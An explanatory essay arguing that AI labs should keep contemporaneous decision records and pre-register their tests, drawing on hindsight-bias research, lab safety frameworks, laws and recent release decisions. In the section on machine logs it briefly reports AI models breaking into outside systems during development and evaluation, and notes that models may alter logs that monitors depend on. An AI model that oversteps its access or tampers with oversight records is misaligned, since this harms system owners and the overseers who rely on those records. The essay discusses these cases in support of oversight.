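# Recording high-stakes decisions at AI labs as they are made, for later scientific study

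## Why accounts given after the outcome are unreliable

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Some of their decisions will matter to outsiders for years. A release decision determines whether a lab makes a new model available, to whom and with which safeguards. A pause decision determines whether a lab stops training or using a model, and what would have to change before it resumes. When somebody raises a safety concern, an escalation decision determines whether the concern reaches a person with the authority to act on it.

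Most of what the public knows about high-stakes decisions at AI labs comes from interviews, company posts, memoirs and testimony, nearly always given by people who already knew how things had turned out. A contemporaneous record is made before, during or within days of a decision, and before anyone knows the outcome. Examples include dated forecasts, private notes, meeting minutes and interviews that go straight into an archive. A decision record combines all such documents about one decision with the evidence the deciders had, the options they weighed and the objections they heard. Researchers could use decision records to study how labs decide and whether they decide well.

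Keeping the file takes time and creates documents that a lab's lawyers might not want. The first reason to keep it anyway is that accounts given after the outcome are prone to three errors. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. In memory reconstruction, people who cannot recall what they once thought rebuild it, partly from what they have learned since.

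These errors have to be corrected in different ways. A lab that has kept its forecasts can look them up to correct a false memory, but that won't stop a reviewer from rating a decision lower because the model went on to cause harm.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the founding experiments. Students at two Israeli universities read short passages about events they were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read the passage with nothing added. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so most of the students in them read something false. All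 the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the passage.

Students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, in all 24 comparisons and by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of beating the Gurkhas, while those who had read that the British won put the chance at 57.2%. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand.

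Fischhoff also asked the students to rate how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In one run of the experiment, the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" was rated 4.28 by students who knew no outcome, 5.78 by those who believed the British had won and 4.11 by those who believed the Gurkhas had. This change in which facts seem important is arguably a bigger problem for reconstructing a lab's decision from interviews than the shift in probabilities. Participants in a release that went badly may overstate how likely the trouble was, and they may also pick out different test results as important than they would have before the release.

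Changing an estimate after learning the outcome is not necessarily an error, because how a thing ended is evidence about how likely it was. Somebody who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown contents should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls, and a student who learns that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff granted this point, and his second experiment addresses it. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Legitimate learning could not justify a shift in their answers, because the task was to set that learning aside. The average shift was still 9.2 points, and chance could explain the difference from the original 10.8.

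In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Guessers who knew the outcome overestimated the other students' foresight by 8.7 points on average. A board member, journalist or judge who looks back at a lab's decision is in much the same position.

Later work found that hindsight bias is modest in size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Effects were smaller in studies that used real events or case histories than in those that used almanac questions. An older meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size expressed in another unit. It also estimated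 that the share of people who might decide differently because of the bias ranged from zero to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures was a preregistered study in Brazil with 431 participants, in which Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found a small effect of 0.12. Both studies repeated the version in which participants read about an unfamiliar event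 and try to ignore its ending. Neither tested how people remember their own forecasts, which is closer to what a lab's staff do when they look back.

Guilbault and colleagues compared studies in which researchers tried to reduce hindsight bias with studies in which they did not, and found that the bias was no smaller in the first group. An interviewer therefore has little reason to expect that asking a lab's staff to forget what happened next will reduce the bias in their accounts.

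### Outcome bias

In the spring of 1974, Hoyt Cupp, the warden of the Oregon State Penitentiary, let Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer and model prisoner, out on an overnight pass. The state legislature had set up the passes to help convicts keep in touch with the outside world. Bowles absconded. In *Hindsight*, a plain-language account of his research, Fischhoff (1974) used the case to show how people treat a decision once it has gone wrong. A local newspaper declared that Bowles's record, "as we read it now", showed that nobody could have trusted him. This is hindsight bias, because the newspaper was reading the record with the knowledge that he had absconded. The governor instead made Cupp's job depend on what Bowles did next, telling Cupp he would have to resign if Bowles committed violence while at large.

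The governor's condition is a nearly pure case of outcome bias. Bowles went on to kidnap a couple and probably murdered them, but that could not change how careful the warden had been when he signed the pass on whatever evidence he had. Fischhoff wrote that good decisions make the most of the available knowledge and may still have bad outcomes. He added that the warden was likely to learn not to issue passes to prisoners who are visibly about to escape, a lesson that would help nobody. The more useful lesson was that the behaviour of released prisoners is hard to predict, and that the state should either design the scheme around that or tell the public about the risk.

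In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested whether outcomes affect how people judge decisions. They described other people's medical decisions and gambles to students, told them everything relevant that the decider had known, and varied the outcome. Students rated the same decision as better thought out, and the decider as more competent, when the outcome was good. The students whom the experimenters asked agreed that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but they counted them anyway.

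Knowing the outcome can make an AI lab's decision look better or worse than it was, and the first error probably gets less attention. If a lab releases a model on thin evidence and nothing bad follows, the release will look like sound judgment, and the next team will cite it as a precedent. A lab that delays a model which later proves harmless will look timid. Telling good decisions from lucky ones requires a record of what the deciders knew at the time and how likely they thought harm was.

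### Memory of one's own decisions

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compared people's memories of their predictions with the predictions they had written down. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the researchers asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, the Americans setting up a permanent mission in Peking, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. The students did not know that there would be a second round. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, they were asked to fill in the same form with the probabilities they had originally given or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given at the time. They then completed a questionnaire on which of the events they believed had happened.

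For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students usually remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% when they did so after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, the pattern was much weaker, at 57%, and could be due to chance.

These percentages measure how many students misremembered, not how far their memories moved. The sample was also small, at 116 students, and the difference between the short and the long delay is only borderline statistically significant. But the design has a strength that most studies of hindsight lack, because it compares each student's memory with what that student had written by hand.

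Some students in the study had missed the first round and could only guess afterwards what they would have forecast. Their guesses leaned in the same direction as the memories of students who had made forecasts, and about as often. There was therefore little sign that making a forecast protects a person's memory of it. The benefit comes from keeping the written forecast and rereading it. Fischhoff and Beyth described what goes wrong without that record. Someone gives an event a 30% chance, is surprised when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. They resolve to be better prepared for events they rate at 50%, and are surprised again when another event they rated at 30% happens.

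Experts also seem to make this mistake, and they are a closer match than students guessing at diplomacy to executives deciding on matters they know well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from professional political commentators. According to *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of Tetlock's work for *The New Yorker*, the experts routinely claimed afterwards to have been more certain of what happened than their forecasts showed. Some became defensive when the researchers pointed this out.

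The best-known check on a participant's memory of real decisions is Ulric Neisser's 1981 study of John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel. Dean testified to the Senate in 1973 about conversations that Nixon, it later emerged, had taped. Neisser, a psychologist, compared the testimony with the transcripts. Dean was often wrong about particular conversations, even about their gist, and he remembered his own part as more central than it had been. But he was right that there was a cover-up and that the people he named had taken part in it. A historian could probably rely on a witness like Dean to learn whether a lab was worried about a model, but would need a record made at the time to learn who raised the worry, at which meeting, and what the chief executive answered.

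In 1992 the management scholar Brian Golden published a study in which he asked chief executives about their organisation's strategy, then returned two years later and asked what the strategy had been at the time of the first interview. Many gave a different answer, even though strategy is an important part of a chief executive's job and two years is a short time in an organisation's history.

### Two accounts of GPT-2

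A dispute over OpenAI's account of its own history illustrates these problems. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and at first declined to release the full version. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that a March 2025 OpenAI post on its approach to safety attributed this caution to an outdated belief. The belief was that artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in one sudden leap. People who expect a leap have only today's systems to practise on, so they treat them "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

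Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had been closely involved in the discussions about the release. He objected that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, an approach it now recommends as iterative deployment. He wrote that "none of it" was based on expecting a sudden leap. He also suspected that the retelling was meant to make concerns seem alarmist until somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

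Documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the reasons OpenAI gave. In its February announcement, the company attributed the decision to concerns about malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It did not cite a sudden leap to general intelligence as a reason. It called the decision an experiment and said it would discuss it again in six months. It released a small version of the model immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

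That does not fully refute OpenAI's later account. The 2025 post was about what staff had assumed, and a public announcement is weak evidence of that. Some critics in 2019 thought the stated reasons were a publicity stunt. Brundage was also defending, from memory, work he had helped to do six years earlier. By 2025 both sides knew that GPT-2 had done no great damage, which makes the caution of 2019 look more excessive than it may have been given the evidence at the time.

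A page or two written in early 2019 would do much to settle the matter if it gave the probability staff assigned to serious misuse, their reasons, and what they expected to learn from waiting. If such a record exists, OpenAI has not published it.

### Reasons that come after the act

Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision of 1943, American courts have judged a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, and have rejected better grounds that its lawyers thought of later. The rule does not apply to private labs, which can explain their decisions at any time, but the reasoning behind it does, and in 2026 a court applied that reasoning in a case about an AI company.

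On Friday, February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company had refused to let the Department of Defense use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. When Anthropic sued, the government produced a four-page memo as its entire rationale. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo on Monday, March 2, three days after Hegseth's directive and the day before the date on the formal designation.

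In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin noted that the memorandum came after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. She inferred from the timing that officials had put the record together afterwards to support a conclusion Hegseth had already announced. Every document supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit itself, except a vendor's report of February 26, which offered no evidence of the supposed risk. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an agency had also begun with a preference. Lin answered that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider, while Michael had taken one business day.

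The stated reasons also changed. In a declaration of March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By March 24 he had dropped that claim and wrote only of the risk in future updates to the model. Lin ruled that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. MINT Research, which summarises AI news, reported that a separate designation under another statute was still before a federal appeals court at the end of August.

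The case also shows a limit of the argument for contemporaneous records. Michael wrote his memorandum the day before the formal designation, so it was a record made at the time of that action, yet it did not persuade the court. He was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's own rules assign such risk assessments to its intelligence under secretary. On March 4, two days after he had described the company as hostile and an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin treated the email as further evidence of pretext. Michael wrote both documents in the same week, the memorandum to justify a decision and the email to get a deal done.

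A lab's staff can write records with later readers in mind in the same way, especially if they expect a regulator or a court to read them. They can also be sincere but wrong. Before Nixon's trips, Fischhoff and Beyth's students gave some events no chance of happening. As far as the students could tell afterwards, one in ten of those events happened. The forms still recorded what the students had believed, including their mistakes.

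## Choosing what to record, and what labs already write down

A lab cannot keep a full record of every decision, and staff who have to document trivial ones will soon fill in the form without thinking. The lab therefore needs a rule for which decisions to record. A reasonable rule is to open a record for any decision that would be hard to reverse, that could contribute to large harm, that informed people disagree about, or that departs from the lab's written policy.

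Each condition needs a definition that a busy manager can apply in a minute. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the clearest case of a decision that is hard to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. For large harm, a lab can borrow a threshold it already uses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote a year later to meet new laws, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The lower threshold is the better trigger for a record, since writing two pages takes far less work than building a safeguard.

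Disagreement counts once someone with relevant knowledge has objected in writing or asked for a more senior person to decide. The manager whose plan drew the objection should not be able to dismiss it as not serious. Departures from policy include missed deadlines, generous readings of a vague clause, and changes to the policy while a decision under it is pending.

Staff have to apply the rule before anyone knows how the decision turned out. If they open files only on decisions that later look important, the archive will consist mostly of major failures and successes, and nobody will be able to check how often the same reasoning led to an ordinary outcome.

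### Decisions not to act

The archive should include actions a lab considered and rejected as well as its releases. For example, a team might consider pausing a training run and decide to continue, or a researcher might suggest one more test before a launch that goes ahead without it. Researchers who see only a lab's actions cannot tell caution from inattention. To them, a lab that considered a pause six times and rejected it each time would look the same as a lab where nobody raised the idea.

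Labs' published policies vary in how well they cover these cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed. If the company determines otherwise, it does not have to publish anything, although wrongly dismissing such risks could do more damage than wrongly finding them. OpenAI's commitment is broader on this point. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and recommend no further action. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, with no exception for such cases.

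Inaction is hard to record because it has no date. A release happens on a particular day, but a proposal can sit in someone's inbox until everyone has forgotten it. One remedy is to set a deadline by which the lab must either act or announce that it won't. Anthropic has tried this. In March 2026 it finished an internal report on whether changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. On May 5, a few days before the deadline, Anthropic announced that it would not set a goal. It explained that it had already begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that a separate deadline would not speed up the work. Without the six-week limit, the company might have dropped the subject without announcing it.

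### The fields of a full record

A decision record should let someone who was not there work out what the deciders faced and what they thought. It needs nine fields:

- The question, in the words the deciders used, and what would happen if they did nothing. "Can we launch on Tuesday?" and "Should we launch this model at all?" invite different answers.
- The options, including the ones that somebody ruled out early, with a line on why.
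- The evidence the deciders saw, in the exact version they saw, and what they knew to be missing.
- Forecasts of what would follow from the options, with probabilities and dates.
- The reasons that decided the matter, including commercial ones.
- Dissent: who objected, in their own words, and what answer they got. If nobody objected, the record should say whether anyone had asked for objections.
- The decider, meaning the person or body with the authority to choose, as distinct from those who gave advice.
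- The time when the question arose, when the deciders chose, and when somebody wrote the record.
- What would change the decision, stated as something observable, and who is watching for it.

The exact version matters because labs edit their documents. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. In the note, the company said it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and had put results from the new versions in an appendix. Dating the change was good practice, but readers of the amended card still have to separate those results from the information the deciders had at release.

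Dates can also expose a reason that somebody supplied later, as the date on the government's memorandum did in the Anthropic supply chain case.

### What labs require of themselves

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page on December 2. Its main record is the Risk Report, a published assessment of the risks of the company's models and of its decisions about them, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months. The report must cover the ways a model might cause catastrophe, the evidence on its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and why, so evidence and reasons are both well covered.

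The policy also specifies who decides, at least by office. Staff draft the report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They must promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. If the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other developers' models make the world risky anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

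The internal criticism is the closest thing in the policy to a dissent field. But Anthropic does not commit to publishing it, and staff may use it to improve the draft. When they revise a paragraph to answer an objection, the final report can lose any sign of the objection and look as if everyone had agreed from the start. Researchers studying the decision will need the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

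When Anthropic starts using a sufficiently risky model internally between two Risk Reports, the policy also requires the next report to discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still appears reasonable in light of noteworthy new information. This is a useful check on the company, but a poor substitute for a record made at the time, because as much as six months may have passed and the staff by then know how the model has behaved. They also have to address in one passage whether the decision was sound given what they knew then and whether they would make it again now, and outcome bias tends to make people confuse these two questions. A short note written on the day of the decision would let them answer each separately.

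At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on what a model can do and, if the model needs safeguards, a second report on how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the full board can reverse a decision.

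OpenAI promises to document its advisers' reasoning internally. For the chief executive's decision, it promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" when it releases a major model. If the advisers opposed a release and the chief executive went ahead, OpenAI would have a record of their argument and would publish its case for releasing, but nobody would have to write down why the advice did not persuade the chief executive. If the chief executive decided to hold a model back, OpenAI would not have to publish any reasons.

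The version of the Preparedness Framework behind these rules dates from April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the milder word "evolve". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still measured the company's new model against the framework's thresholds and linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor since.

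Unlike the older document, the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has OpenAI document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Those conditions are close to the last field on the list, what would change the decision, but OpenAI documents them only when it accepts a risk.

Google DeepMind has published less about how it decides. It lists version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, as the newest. The framework (Google, 2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve the case before general release.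 Google's update on its responsible AI work (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review as the forum that approves model releases. A separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A safety case is probably a thorough record of reasons, but its writers are arguing for a conclusion, so it is unlikely to contain the best case against release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the framework update overall but calls the update's new governance section thin, and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

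### What the law requires

The most extensive record-keeping requirements are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the documentation measure in its safety chapter, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, though they don't have to gather this material in one place until the EU's AI Office asks for it. They must keep documents about a serious incident for at least five years.

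The code requires signatories to report their reasons as well as their results. In a Model Report to the AI Office, they must justify accepting the model's risks, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how they decided to proceed. OpenAI's wording about conditions that may no longer hold is close to the second of these requirements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. If a company redacts part of a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also explain changes to its framework, but it does not have to give its reasons for releasing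 each model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, began as a stricter law on records. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Even that bill did not require developers to record the reasons for their decisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The earlier retention rule may not have survived, so a lab should take its retention period from the amended text.

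A company could comply with all these rules and still have no list of the options it rejected, no probabilities, and no record of who disagreed with a release. The retention periods are also short for some purposes. A historian studying a 2026 decision in 2040 would depend on the company having kept documents it was free to destroy.

### Testing the list on a published decision

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and declined to make it generally available. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and other organisations, in a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published an announcement and a long system card. In the card, the company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it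 to withhold the model. The possible harm alone would be enough to qualify this decision for a record.

The table marks what Anthropic published against the nine fields. Its internal file may well be fuller.

| Field | Mark | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Partial | The decision, from which a reader can infer the question |
| Options | Partial | General release and release to selected partners, with no full comparison of alternatives such as a short delay |
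| Evidence | Present | Detailed test results, with examples of the flaws the model had found |
| Forecasts | Partial | A warning that similar abilities would soon spread, without a probability or a date |
| Reasons | Present | The danger of misuse, and the value of a head start for defenders |
| Dissent | Absent | No account of objections to the decision |
| Decider | Partial | The company as a whole, with no named person or body |
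| Time | Partial | The date of the announcement, but not of the decision |
| What would change it | Partial | Better safeguards, which would allow a wider release of similar models, with no test for when they are good enough |

This is a lot of disclosure by industry standards, and a later researcher could use it to reconstruct the argument for caution quite well. But they could not tell how close the decision was. The published documents are consistent with everyone at Anthropic agreeing within an hour, and also with half the leadership wanting to release the model.

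The missing probabilities are hard to supply because the obvious forecast can't be checked. It is how likely serious attacks would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, and withholding the model means that nobody will find out. A forecaster also needs to predict events that can be checked whichever option the company picks, such as when another developer will offer a comparable model to the public, or what share of reported flaws software makers will have repaired within three months. If a rival had released a similar model a few weeks later without much harm, the case for withholding would look weaker, but Anthropic would learn something about its own judgment only if it had written down what it expected.

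Google faced a similar choice that autumn. It decided to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and to restrict who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, with a chapter on misuse organised by type of danger. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example, goes from the threats Google considered to the model's results against its thresholds, outside testing and a conclusion. This layout suits evidence, but comparing the two companies' decisions would also require knowing what options each thought it had and how sure it was.

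### Machine logs

Lab computers also automatically log commands, changes to code, training runs, the actions of AI agents and who opened a file, usually with the time to the second. Hindsight cannot distort these entries, and nobody words them carefully in case a judge reads them.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic says it aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them. The purpose is to catch theft, sabotage and tampering with training, whether by employees, outside attackers or the models themselves. Researchers studying the company's decisions could also use the records to check which test results existed on the morning of a release and whether anyone had opened them.

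Logs can also reveal events that nobody noticed when they happened. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during earlier evaluations, Axios reported in August. Anthropic could learn of this only because the evaluations had left traces that it could examine later. Interviews would not have revealed the breaches, because people cannot recall events they never knew about.

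An empty log proves little unless the reader knows what it covered. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools, so a lack of alerts from a run before then could mean that the model behaved well or that the run was not monitored. Logs can also be altered, and the models that labs worry about are increasingly able to do this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists, as a possible safeguard, logging all agent actions in a database that nobody can edit. A decision record should therefore state which systems were logging, and whoever starts the record should copy the relevant entries into it before routine deletion removes them.

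Even a complete log rarely contains a reason. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. If an alert arrives at 2:02 a.m. and an engineer dismisses it at 2:20, the log will hold both times and the engineer's name. The engineer may have recognised a harmless test, or may have been unsure and reluctant to stop an expensive run with a deadline approaching. A later reader could learn which from a one-sentence note typed at 2:20, but six months afterwards the engineer may not remember.

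## Pre-registration: fixing forecasts and rules before the results

In pre-registration, a lab fixes its predictions, tests and decision rules in a dated document before anyone has seen the results. If the lab instead decides what the scores mean after testing a model, people who want to launch can usually find an interpretation that lets them. Pre-registration makes this harder. It also helps later readers judge whether a different result would have changed what the lab did, which they may not learn from an engineer's note on why the lab dismissed an alert.

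### How scientists use it

Before collecting data, a researcher writes down the hypothesis, the test, the analysis, and the rule for deciding whether the hypothesis has passed. The researcher then uploads the document to a repository that date-stamps it and records any later changes. Researchers who depart from the plan are supposed to declare and explain the change in the finished paper. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, add that the document may stay closed for a while but must eventually be open to scrutiny, which is the main difference from careful private planning.

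In 1866 the logician John Venn described a man who showed off a bullet hole in the exact centre of a small target on a barn door. The man had aimed only at the door, then chalked the target around the hole. Researchers can do the same kind of thing without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a team plans to test whether a supplement changes blood pressure in either direction, and the result falls just short of statistical significance. If the team then tests only for a change in the direction the data point, the chance of a false positive doubles from 5% to 10%. Without a dated plan, readers of the paper can't tell that the team switched tests.

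A pre-registered study can still be badly designed, and some valuable research is exploratory and has no hypothesis to register. A team with a registered plan may also run analyses it did not foresee, as long as it labels them as exploratory.

A stricter version, the registered report, involves a journal from the start. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before doing the study. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the plan is sound, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret their findings in line with the evidence. Reviewers of the finished paper check those two conditions and may not reopen the argument about the methods. Neither the researchers nor the journal then gains anything from a positive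 result.

### The evidence, and its limits

Clinical trials have the longest history of pre-registration. A 1997 US law was the first to require it, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. By 2005, a committee of leading medical editors had made registration a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered before publication, 2 (8%) found one.

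Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, and the later period could have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin wrote that their design could not show that registration caused the fall. They could rule out that it happened because later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, since the share using placebos barely changed. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. The institute had also become directly involved in most of the later trials. Another reason for doubt is that, by the dates they list, 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before the registry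 opened, so many were probably under way when they were registered.

In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Chambers and Tzavella warn against crediting the whole gap to the format. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their study whatever the results may test riskier ideas, and the format may attract people who were already careful.

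Plain pre-registration may do less than a registered report, in which a journal agrees in advance to accept whatever result comes. One comparison matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and left out registered reports. The share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others, though the pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. When a lab writes down its own rule, the practice is closer to plain pre-registration, because nobody outside the lab has agreed to accept the result. A board could take the journal's role by approving the test and the rule before the results arrive.

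Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for the first studies to earn a pre-registration badge in *Psychological Science*. They dropped 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which document was final or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plans completely, 1 disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. These deviations most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

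Many of these deviations were probably harmless. Claesen and colleagues counted copying errors as deviations, and one team disclosed that it had recruited 81 children instead of 80. But a reader can't tell which ones are harmless without seeing them. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, a later check of 300 studies, also found that undisclosed deviations were frequent and that plans often lacked methodological details. A lab should therefore name someone, preferably from outside the team that ran the test, to compare each registration with what the lab then did.

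### From an experiment to a release decision

AI research has been slow to adopt pre-registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that the field's publication venues did not require it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes registering the decision criteria for safety tests before deployment decisions. Labs' capability thresholds, including OpenAI's Critical level, are already a kind of rule, but they are usually worded so that people can disagree about whether a given score has reached them.

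In this invented example, a lab is about to test whether a new model can attack computer systems. On March 2 its safety team writes down the claim to be tested, that the model's hacking ability is too limited to call for more than ordinary safeguards. The team then specifies the test: a fixed set of 40 hacking tasks, an exact copy of the model, a six-hour limit and one attempt at each task. The model solves a task if it retrieves a secret string from the target machine, and a script checks the string. If the test machine crashes, the team will rerun that task once.

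The lab then writes down its decision rule, which is to add stronger safeguards before release if the model solves 10 or more tasks and to use ordinary safeguards otherwise. The head of safety and the executive who will make the decision sign the document. Participants can separately record their own probabilities for the result.

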